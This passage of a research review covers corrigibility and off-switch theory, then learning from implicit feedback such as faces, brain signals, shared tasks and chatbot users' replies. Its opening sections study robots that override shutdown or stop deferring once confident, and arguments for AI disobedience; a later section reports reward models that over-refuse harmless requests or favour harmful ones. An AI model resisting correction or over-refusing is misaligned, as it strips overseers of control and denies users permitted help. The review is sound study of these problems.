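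*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another failure that the check would miss. Suppose the robot can shelve a book with or without a bookmark but records both as "shelve". The owner always orders it to use a bookmark. The robot predicts "shelve" every time and passes the check, then shelves every book without a bookmark. If the robot confused shutting down with another action in the same way, it could pass the check and then permanently ignore orders to stop.

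### The case for obedience

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience, because their models of people are almost certain to be wrong. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

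The case for obedience is strongest when the robot has become confident in a wrong belief about what its owner wants, a problem that a later section explains. The robot then treats a correction as another of its owner's mistakes, so her order has the least influence when she most needs it to work. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for situations where every other safeguard has failed, so it should work even if the robot's beliefs are wrong.

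He illustrates this with a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 for half of all people and −50 for the other half. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates the −50 as +54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders and however much it learns about her. In 5% of all cases she loses 50 as a result. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she could gain in the other cases.

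Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot will override that command too. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. Her average reward is then 0.9. The proof that a robot gains from acting on its own estimate doesn't apply, because it requires a correct posterior, which the faulty robot can't reach by collecting more orders.

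Even a hard-coded command can fail if the robot avoids situations where the person can use it. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

### Deferring because of uncertainty

Another approach is to build a robot that defers because it is uncertain about its belief. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once, because she stops the robot only if the action would be bad for her.

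Neth (2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

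If the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant may mishear Alice's answer. The gain from asking is so small here that if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. An assistant that could ask and then overrule a doubtful no would lose nothing by asking, but it would no longer be deferring to her.

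The same trade-off arises when the person herself makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the value *U* of an action is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules its best guess})$$

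The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision tracks the value of the action. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. For a car driving a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the child's choices reveal little about whether it is driving well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

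This creates a problem for a system that adds up signals, because each signal tends to reduce σ² and so weaken the incentive to wait. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, objects that an AI uncertain about its goal may prefer to learn the goal by observing people rather than let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. That is harmless if its belief is right, but if its model was wrong from the start, it stops deferring while it is still mistaken. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

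Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with robots that learned from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy preferences and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer to the person. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes deferred. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. It treated that estimate as certain, so by its calculation, letting a person who sometimes errs decide could only make the result worse.

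This is compatible with the finding that a maximum-likelihood robot, which also keeps a single estimate, is especially obedient to a first order. A robot with a single estimate may follow an order it has just received and still have no reason to ask for one. By the time the maximum-likelihood robot acts, the order has changed its estimate, while the robot in the 2025 study decides whether to defer before it learns the human's decision.

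Even a well-calibrated robot and a perfectly rational person may do better if the robot sometimes acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether its code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

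If the assistant always asks, she has to decide from the version alone and approves only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can first tell her everything it has observed. This suggests that a home robot should explain its doubts about an order before it considers refusing.

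### Giving orders priority over the belief

If confidence can remove the reason to defer, a designer can make deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference to commands and access to the off switch their own reward terms, which rank above the task, so no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh a command. The paper also shows that a system can be open to correction without being beneficial, or the reverse.

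*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise allows for a system to defer even when it believes it understands better, but warns against too much deference. If a system running a city's power grid let a single person shut it down, many people could suffer or die. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates should be able to disobey instructions that would be counterproductive or unsafe to follow. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models such disobedience as a game between a human leader and an AI follower, and cites research suggesting that an agent must be able to understand and obey instructions before it can override them selectively.

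The right balance therefore depends on how much harm obeying the order could do. Shelving a book is easy to undo and stopping a household robot is usually safe, so the robot can follow both orders even when it thinks they are mistakes. It can obey without discarding what it has learned, just as it also obeys every order during the trial period of the first-order check while it continues to learn. In the example at the start of this section, it could shelve the book that evening, remain 93% sure that the owner generally wants her books left open, and leave the next one alone.

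## Experiments with faces, brain signals and shared tasks

In most of the experiments so far, people knew they were teaching. They pressed keys, pushed a robot's arm or compared two clips. Several research groups have also tested whether a system can learn from implicit feedback, using people's faces, brain activity and the way they do their part of a shared task.

### EMPATHIC and the taxi game

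For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues recorded the faces of 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants couldn't control the taxi, but they gained or lost a dollar for every point. Each began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. The researchers told them that the study would record their reactions, but not that a machine might learn from those reactions. By contrast, earlier studies of facial feedback had asked people to teach with their expressions.

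Because of the payments, the researchers could assume they knew what every participant wanted, so they could label each recorded reaction with the reward the taxi had just received. To produce plenty of mistakes, they made the taxi chase passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random.

Before relying on a network, the researchers checked whether people could read the faces. Six of them watched one recording of each participant beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. The score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, which means putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to do significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple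 tests. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the six couldn't reliably extract it.

Two of the researchers also noted every smile, frown, nod and similar gesture without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically about 1.5 seconds later. Smiles were common but had little connection with either, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars looked very similar, even though one cost five times as much as the other.

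### From a face to a belief

EMPATHIC uses existing software to measure facial movements and head position in each frame of video. A neural network then processes a window of these measurements around an event. Reactions were most likely between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so the researchers searched that range for the best window. The window they chose began at the event, so the network didn't use earlier reactions, such as wincing before a crash. Unlike the delay models described earlier, a window doesn't divide a reaction among events. If the taxi picks up a passenger and hits a roadblock a second later, the same grimace can count towards both.

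The network estimates the probabilities that each event was worth +6, −1 or −5. Its input shows only the person, not the game, so a designer can try the network on a different task. The researchers also trained it to predict which gestures they had noted, which helped it learn from a small amount of data.

The three rewards can be assigned to the three kinds of object in six ways, and the system keeps a probability for each. After an event, it multiplies each assignment's probability by the network's probability for the reward that the assignment gives the object involved. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and, from the observer's face, the network gives a 40% probability to +6 and 30% to each of the other two rewards. The combined probability of the two assignments in which passengers are worth +6 then rises from 33% to 40%. After ten such reactions it would be 90%, although no single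 reaction was strong evidence.

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the face given the reward, but the network estimates the probability of the reward given the face. The two are proportional when the three kinds of event are equally common. That should have been roughly true here, because the taxi chose its targets at random.

### How well the taxi learned

The researchers first tested the network on one session per person that they had kept out of training. The rankings it inferred were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Without the extra task of predicting gestures, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). However, the network had already learned from other recordings of the same people.

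Ten new people each took part in one session of a live test. The taxi updated its belief from their reactions and drove according to the most likely ranking. In nine sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random, and in eight the difference was significant. In seven sessions, the final belief favoured rewards that lead to optimal behaviour. If those rewards are the two rankings with passengers first, random guessing would produce at least seven such sessions only about 2% of the time.

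The belief converged on those two rankings in only three sessions. The taxi could still do well in other sessions, because knowing that passengers are best is enough to choose the right target. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to test friends in their homes, without payment or a practice game. Cui and colleagues suspect that this weakened the results, although friends may also react more openly than strangers.

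The researchers then tried the network on a robot arm that sorted objects. The robot earned 2 points for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for putting in anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight fixed movements. The movements lasted much longer than the network's window, so they averaged its scores over each movement, and then over everyone who watched it. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). Each average covered about 12 people, so the result applies to reading a group's faces, which is easier than reading one person's.

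Another experiment tested whether reactions could overcome a bad initial belief. The researchers started from six different priors and fed in the network's predictions for the held-out sessions in random order, repeating this 100 times. From four of the six, the belief reached the true ranking. The hardest prior gave 90% probability to a ranking that correctly put passengers first but swapped roadblocks and parked cars. The other five rankings shared the remaining 10%, so the true one started at 2%, and the wrong one was 45 times as likely. Reactions to the two kinds of crash look so alike that each one changes these odds only slightly. If an average reaction multiplied the odds in favor of the true ranking by 1.1, it would take about 40 reactions for the two rankings to become equally likely.

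EMPATHIC worked under favourable conditions. In the main study, participants sat in an isolated room and gave the taxi their full attention, so the system did not have to separate reactions to the taxi from reactions to distractions. The tasks were small, and the system only had to learn about three known kinds of event. When the researchers trained networks to judge every move, such as whether it was the best one available, none did better than always predicting the average. Two moves in quick succession have almost the same video but can deserve different labels. A home robot would face this problem if its owner disliked both how it handled a book and where it put the book.

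### Brain signals that follow a mistake

When a person notices an error, her brain produces a brief electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes on her scalp can record it as a dip in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity. The response is involuntary and also occurs when she silently watches a machine make a mistake.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's brain signals as they watched a program find its way through a maze, making one move every 1.5 seconds. Software examined the first 0.8 seconds of signal after each move and decided whether the response indicated an error. A signal recorded so soon after a move is unlikely to be a response to a different one, so it is much easier to match to the right move than a frown is.

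Across 12 people, the software correctly identified an average of 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones. It did little better than chance for one person and was right at least about 80% of the time for another. At a consistency of 0.7, the accumulation rule needs about ten independent readings of a move to determine with 95% confidence whether it was wrong. But the software's errors were not fully independent, because some mistakes were harder to detect than others: it detected 77% of moves in the wrong direction but 72% of the mistakes in which the program did not move. Repeated readings therefore help less with mistakes that produce weaker brain signals.

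The researchers compared these readings with labels from online workers, who pressed one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. At the same pace, the workers caught only 53% of wrong moves, even after the researchers excluded anyone who had labelled fewer than half the moves. The workers were unsupervised, though, so this doesn't show that EEG is better than a careful person pressing keys.

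A decoder also doesn't need new training for every task. The researchers trained one on a game about catching a falling egg and used it unchanged on the maze. It gave a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen right move about 81% of the time, compared with 89% for a decoder trained on the maze itself.

### Fitting a reward to noisy readings

The simplest way to use these readings is to penalize the program whenever the software detects an error. This helped the program learn the maze faster, but it required a person to watch throughout training, for an average of 2,070 moves. It also penalized good moves when the software falsely detected an error.

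Xu and colleagues instead had each person watch up to 20 games before training began. They then looked for a function that rates every move in every position and best explains all the readings together. They assumed that a person would choose moves according to the noisy-choice model, and adjusted the ratings to maximise

$$\sum \Big[\pi(a \mid s)\,(1-e) + \big(1-\pi(a \mid s)\big)\,e\Big]$$

Here *e* is 1 if the software detected an error and 0 if it didn't, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that someone with these ratings would choose move *a* in position *s*.

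If the same move gets seven readings of "fine" and three of "error", it contributes 7π + 3(1 − π), or 3 + 4π, to the sum, so the fit favours a higher probability for that move. Only the difference between the two counts affects the fit, as with the labels in Advise. The probabilities of all moves in one position must add up to one, so the fit favours the move whose "fine" readings outnumber its "error" readings by the most. A neural network produces the ratings, and it can also apply what it learns to similar positions.

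The researchers turned these ratings into an extra reward and added it to the maze's reward for reaching the target. They reduced the extra reward's weight as training went on, so that any remaining errors would matter less once the program had learned from its own wins and losses. This method needed 506 readings on average, or about 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. The program still learned faster than with constant feedback, and about 2.25 times as fast as with none. In two people whose readings were 71% and 78% accurate, the method also did better than a network that learned to reproduce the labels.

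### Newer work with a robot arm

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used brain signals in a harder task, where a simulated robot arm had to carry a can past obstacles. With rewards only for success and penalties for collisions, the arm never succeeded in tests late in training. Adding a reward based on EEG raised its success rate to 39%, while a hand-designed reward for following a good path raised it to 54%. The EEG decoders were mostly 70–90% accurate, even though each was trained only on other people's brain signals.

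The group's next study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the readings counted. If *p* is the decoder's probability of an error and *w* is the weight, the extra reward is

$$w\,(0.5 - p)$$

A reading of 50% therefore changes nothing, and a confident reading changes the reward most. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals and 30–37% at weights of 0.1 to 0.3. Its success rate fell to 26% at a weight of 0.4 and 14% at 0.5. At the highest weight it also had the fewest collisions, perhaps because it had become too cautious to finish the task. The best weight is uncertain because the results varied so much, but they fit the earlier finding that noisy feedback can do harm when it has too much influence.

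Both studies replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so none of these people had seen the simulated arm. In the second study, Kim and colleagues say they fed in the recordings one after another, but they don't explain how they matched recordings of perceived errors to the arm's bad moves. Without such a match, the recordings would contain no information about the moves, and any improvement would need another explanation. The maze experiment, in which people watched the moves they were judging, is better evidence that a system can learn from brain signals.

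### What a partner's own actions reveal

People who share a job with a robot also show what they want by how they do their own part. If an owner always puts a bookmark in before closing a book, the robot can guess that she wants it to do the same.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this idea by having a robot pass ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person might prefer to add cheese before sauce, for example, or to have only one ingredient on the table at a time. The robot had information about which ingredients the pizza needed but not about these preferences, which the researchers represented with eight weights.

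They assumed that the same weights govern the person's own actions and what she wants the robot to do. If she adds the cheese first, the robot treats this as a noisy choice over everything she could have done at that point, and infers that it should bring her the cheese first. She can also press a button to accept or reject the robot's latest action. For either kind of feedback, the likelihood of the preference weights θ is

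$$P(\text{feedback} \mid \theta) = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{accepted}} e^{\beta R_\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a \in \text{all}} e^{\beta R_\theta(a)}}$$

A higher β here means the person is more rational. When she accepts an action, that action is the only one in the top sum. When she rejects it, the top sum contains all the alternatives, because she hasn't said which she would prefer.

A rejection can therefore be much weaker evidence than an acceptance. Suppose β is 1, the robot had five possible actions, and the one it took was either one unit better or one unit worse than the others. Pressing "accept" multiplies the odds that it was better by 4.8, while pressing "reject" multiplies the odds that it was worse by only 1.5. Her own actions work like acceptances because each one picks out a particular choice, and they provide evidence even when she doesn't press any buttons.

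In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the robot learned best when it used both kinds of feedback. The average distance between its estimated weights and the true ones was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated person pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake. The robot's estimates were worse when it misjudged how rational the person's own actions were, especially when it overestimated their rationality.

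The researchers then had 21 people make three pizzas each with a real robot. The participants, mostly students, chose a preference from a set the researchers had explained. The robot didn't adapt as they worked. Afterwards, the researchers estimated each person's β from a practice pizza and calculated what the robot would have learned.

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would differ from the best ones |
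|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The differences in the first column fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise interpreting them cautiously. In the second column, the robot's choices were slightly worse when it used both actions and buttons than when it used actions alone. The study therefore tentatively supports learning from a partner's actions, but adding buttons clearly helped only in simulation.

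The assumption of shared preferences won't always hold either. An owner may leave her books open because she is tired, and may be glad to have a robot put them away.

### A robot in a shopping mall

The pizza researchers had to choose how to combine two kinds of evidence about the same preferences. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) instead had to deal with reasonable measures of a good conversation that favoured different behaviour. They placed a 28-centimetre humanoid robot beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It had more than 1,400 encounters with visitors, giving directions and chatting.

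The robot could speak slowly, normally or fast, and give concise or detailed answers, which made six settings. The researchers compared three criteria for a successful conversation: a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7, an ending with thanks or a goodbye, and at least two exchanges. Three of the researchers watched by camera and voted on whether each conversation met the last two.

To choose a setting, the robot used Thompson sampling, a method that balances trying uncertain options against using successful ones. The robot kept a probability distribution over each setting's possible success rates, drew one random value from each distribution and used the setting with the highest value. A setting with little data has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for the robot to try it again. The robot did a separate run of about 480 conversations for each measure of success,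 starting each run with a few trials of every setting.

For satisfaction ratings, the robot chose normal speed with detailed answers half the time, but normal speed with concise answers ended with the highest success rate, 63.3%. The table shows results for the other two measures, with the number of conversations in brackets.

| Speech setting | Ended with thanks or goodbye | At least two exchanges |
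|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 33.3% (96) | 59.6% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 0% (9) | 25.0% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 39.2% (148) | 55.6% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 36.2% (105) | 50.0% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 38.6% (114) | 44.4% (27) |
| Fast, detailed | 0% (8) | 59.8% (117) |

Fast, detailed speech kept people talking most successfully, but in the other run, none of its eight conversations ended with thanks or a goodbye. Song and colleagues suggest that quick, dense answers gave people more to respond to, while long answers made it harder to end a conversation neatly. A designer who counted exchanges would therefore choose a different speaking style from one who counted goodbyes, and collecting more of either signal wouldn't show which style visitors prefer.

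The setting also mattered less in some situations than in others. People who approached alone gave lower ratings than groups, and two of the settings did worse at keeping conversations going when there were bystanders. The researchers tested many such combinations, some with very little data, so a few of these patterns may be due to chance. They couldn't show that learning improved the robot's results overall, because they ran the comparison with randomly chosen settings mostly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors.

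### How many signals were enough

The number of signals needed in these experiments depends on the size of the difference, since a handful can reveal a large one but a small one can remain hidden after hundreds. If fast, detailed speech had ended in a goodbye 39% of the time, eight failures in a row would have had only about a 2% chance. But 262 conversations were too few to show whether concise speech produced more goodbyes at normal or fast speed. To reliably distinguish true success rates of 35% and 40%, a designer would need roughly 1,500 conversations with each setting.

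The number also depends on how many separate things the system has to learn. The researchers counted 71 distinct wrong moves in the maze. Checking each one separately, at ten readings per move, would take about 700 readings, not counting those for the right moves. The program used about 500 readings of all kinds because its network could generalise between positions and it could also learn from winning and losing. The taxi had only three kinds of object to rank, so a single session of facial reactions was usually enough to identify the best one, though rarely enough to be sure. After three pizzas, the robot would still have chosen the wrong action about a third of the time, even with the better kinds of feedback.

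A home robot would probably receive useful signals much more slowly. The mall robot learned from hundreds of visitors, but only what worked for them on average, and the laboratory participants spent their sessions concentrating on the task. If an owner reacts once a day to how her robot handles books, the robot would need about ten days to learn her preference from reactions with a consistency of 0.7. At 0.55, which may be more realistic for a face in an ordinary room, it would need about five months.

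## User feedback in conversations with language models

A popular chatbot talks to millions of people a day, and many of their messages show what they thought of its last answer. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary and gets 300 words. If she replies "shorter, please", she found the answer too long. If she replies "thanks", she was probably satisfied. If she asks for a pasta recipe instead, she may have been satisfied or may have given up. These replies are implicit feedback because she wants help with her task and isn't trying to teach the chatbot.

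### Finding feedback in the next message

Researchers usually show a second language model the request, the answer and the user's next message, and ask it which category the message belongs to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses one category for praise and four for complaints: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

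In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. The labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, classified about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as giving no clear feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. When the researchers checked 200 messages by hand, about 86% of those with no clear feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

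Other studies of WildChat found much more feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages. Excluding opening requests, about 36% of messages tried the same task again and included some feedback. That share was 83% after the fifth turn. Under 2% of messages, again excluding opening requests, were praise. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages.

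Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as feedback. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to accept only strong, explicit evidence. Jin and colleagues counted a case where a user asked what hoods signify in an imaginary world, then asked how its different social classes see hoods. The second question suggests what the first answer could have covered, but the user may just have been curious.

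A broader definition raises the feedback rate *L* and probably lowers the consistency *C*. By the earlier formula, doubling *L* helps only if 2*C* − 1 falls by less than about 29%. If 70% of the strict labels are right, a set twice as large is more useful only if more than 64% of its labels are right.

The labelling model also makes mistakes. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Missed feedback mostly reduces the amount of training data, but a false alarm adds a wrong label. Peng and colleagues report that, in a small check, the newer gpt-oss-120b was highly accurate on clearly positive and negative messages.

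Jin and colleagues point out that praise is rare partly because satisfied users often leave. A developer who just counted feedback would find 17 complaints for every thank-you, even if most answers were good. A reward model can still learn from such lopsided data by comparing answers. Rare praise lowers all the scores, but better answers can still score above worse ones.

### From messages to a reward model

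Peng and colleagues used five labels to train their reward model, WildReward. These were, from worst to best, explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. For example, a user who writes "this is wrong" is showing explicit rejection, and one who calls the answer interesting and asks what would happen on a larger scale is showing positive engagement. The labelling model was supposed to choose neutral when the evidence was weak.

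The researchers then searched the neutral messages for hidden approval. When a user praised an answer, the researchers relabelled as positive any neutral message on a similar topic that the user had sent within the previous two turns. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They checked only 20 of these cases, and the assumption that the user approved held in 18. They also corrected the labels on some complaints about refusals and discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labelled replies.

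However, some labels record the opinion of the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than a user's reaction. Its instructions also allowed it to label an unclear message by judging the chatbot's answer itself, marking a good answer as positive and a poor one as rejected. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were made this way, so it is unclear how much of WildReward's ability comes from users' reactions.

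Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same request, but in a chat log each request usually has only one answer. Peng and colleagues therefore trained WildReward to predict the label of a single answer. They numbered the four remaining labels from 1 to 4 and used ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order. For each answer *x*, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is

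$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a user corrected an error, the label is 2, so training raises the first probability and lowers the other two. The answer's score is the average label that the model expects:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid x)$$

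With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Training needs only the order of the labels, although the final score treats them as equally spaced.

Reward models seem to lose little accuracy when they learn from single answers instead of pairs, if there is enough data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted one answer from each pair in a dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers, each labelled good or bad, was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

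Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained mostly on preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the better answer, except on PPE Correctness, where the models had to pick the best of several.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
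| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests, although some competitors had 70 billion parameters. Those two tests both reward factual accuracy, and the hard part of RM-Bench also checks whether length and style bias a model's scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that are wrong. WildReward was less good at predicting human preferences, even though its labels came from human conversations.

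The researchers also used WildReward's scores to train Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model write eight answers to each request, then trained it to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. It rose to only 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers instead.

### Complaints about justified refusals

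Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's house, it refuses, and he replies "useless". The labelling model correctly classifies this as a complaint about the refusal. The label is accurate if the developer only wants to predict user satisfaction, but wrong if the developer wants to measure the quality of the answer, because the chatbot was right to refuse.

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b recheck negative labels for this problem. It first decided whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the refusal was justified because the request was harmful. The check corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset. The table shows how the smaller WildReward model, with 4 billion parameters, did on the normal part of RM-Bench with and without each refinement. In the last two columns, the correct choice is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless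 one.

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refinements | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal check | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No search for hidden approval | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The refusal check raised accuracy on harmful requests from 28.5% to 90.4%, while the chat, maths and code scores changed by about a point. Without the check, the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it had learned to prefer the wrong answer, choosing to help with a harmful request more than 70% of the time.

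The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrected model preferred an unnecessary refusal in 28% of cases instead of 3%. Averaged over the two safety tests, accuracy still rose from about 63% to 81%. But most requests are harmless, so a chatbot trained with the corrected model might refuse many reasonable ones.

So few wrong labels could matter so much because they were all on refusals, which were rare. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies they sampled were refusals. If that also holds for the 186,000 labelled replies, fewer than 1,860 were refusals, and at least 31% of those had wrong labels. Some of the remaining refusals were unjustified, and users were right to complain about them. The training data therefore contained little evidence that refusing could be right, and the many correct labels on recipes and computer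 code couldn't provide it. The loss corrections described earlier wouldn't have helped if they had assumed the average error rate of 0.3% for every label.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Peng and colleagues say in one place that they removed the corrected examples for the comparison, and in another that they left the wrong labels in. The search for hidden approval also changed the refusal score considerably, although it was unrelated to refusals.

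Han and colleagues found a similar bias in a reward model trained on users' reactions at Meta. Their data recorded only whether a user had reacted to each answer with a heart, and users tended not to give hearts to refusals. Using a small safety classifier to remove suspect examples barely reduced the bias. Removing a good refusal that got no heart stops the model from learning that the refusal was bad, but doesn't teach it that the refusal was good. Correcting the label does both, which may explain the difference. Han and colleagues eventually left such examples in the data and relied on a separate reward model for safety.

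WildReward's pipeline evaluated each message before training, discarded most of them and changed some of the remaining labels, so its results don't show that a system can simply add up raw reactions. On the one question where the researchers left a strong shared bias in the data, the model learned the wrong answer.

### Why more users help

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the number of people the labels come from matters. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tried, the dataset with more users produced the better reward model. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared a chatbot trained on conversations from 1,268 users with one trained on the same amount of data from 10 users.

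One reason is that a person tends to repeat her own mistakes, as the Pac-Man experiments suggested. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this. If each user contributes *k* labels and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* labels carry as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 labels from 100 users are worth only about 920 independent ones. The same number from 1,000 users is worth about 5,300.

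More users also bring a wider range of requests, and neither experiment separates this benefit from that of more independent errors. The formula applies only to errors that differ between people, so if most people complain about justified refusals, recruiting more users won't help.

Collecting feedback from more people also can't settle questions on which people want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to every future user who asks the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% of it should. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan has revealed her own preference,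 but most people who ask for a pasta recipe would not want the cheese left out.

### Learning from what the complaint says

A user who writes "Make it shorter" explains what was wrong and how to fix it, but labeling the message "negative" discards most of that information. Jin and colleagues used it by having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answer in response to the user's message. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original using DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They also used another prompt to summarize each user's preferences from earlier conversations, and gave the model this short summary.

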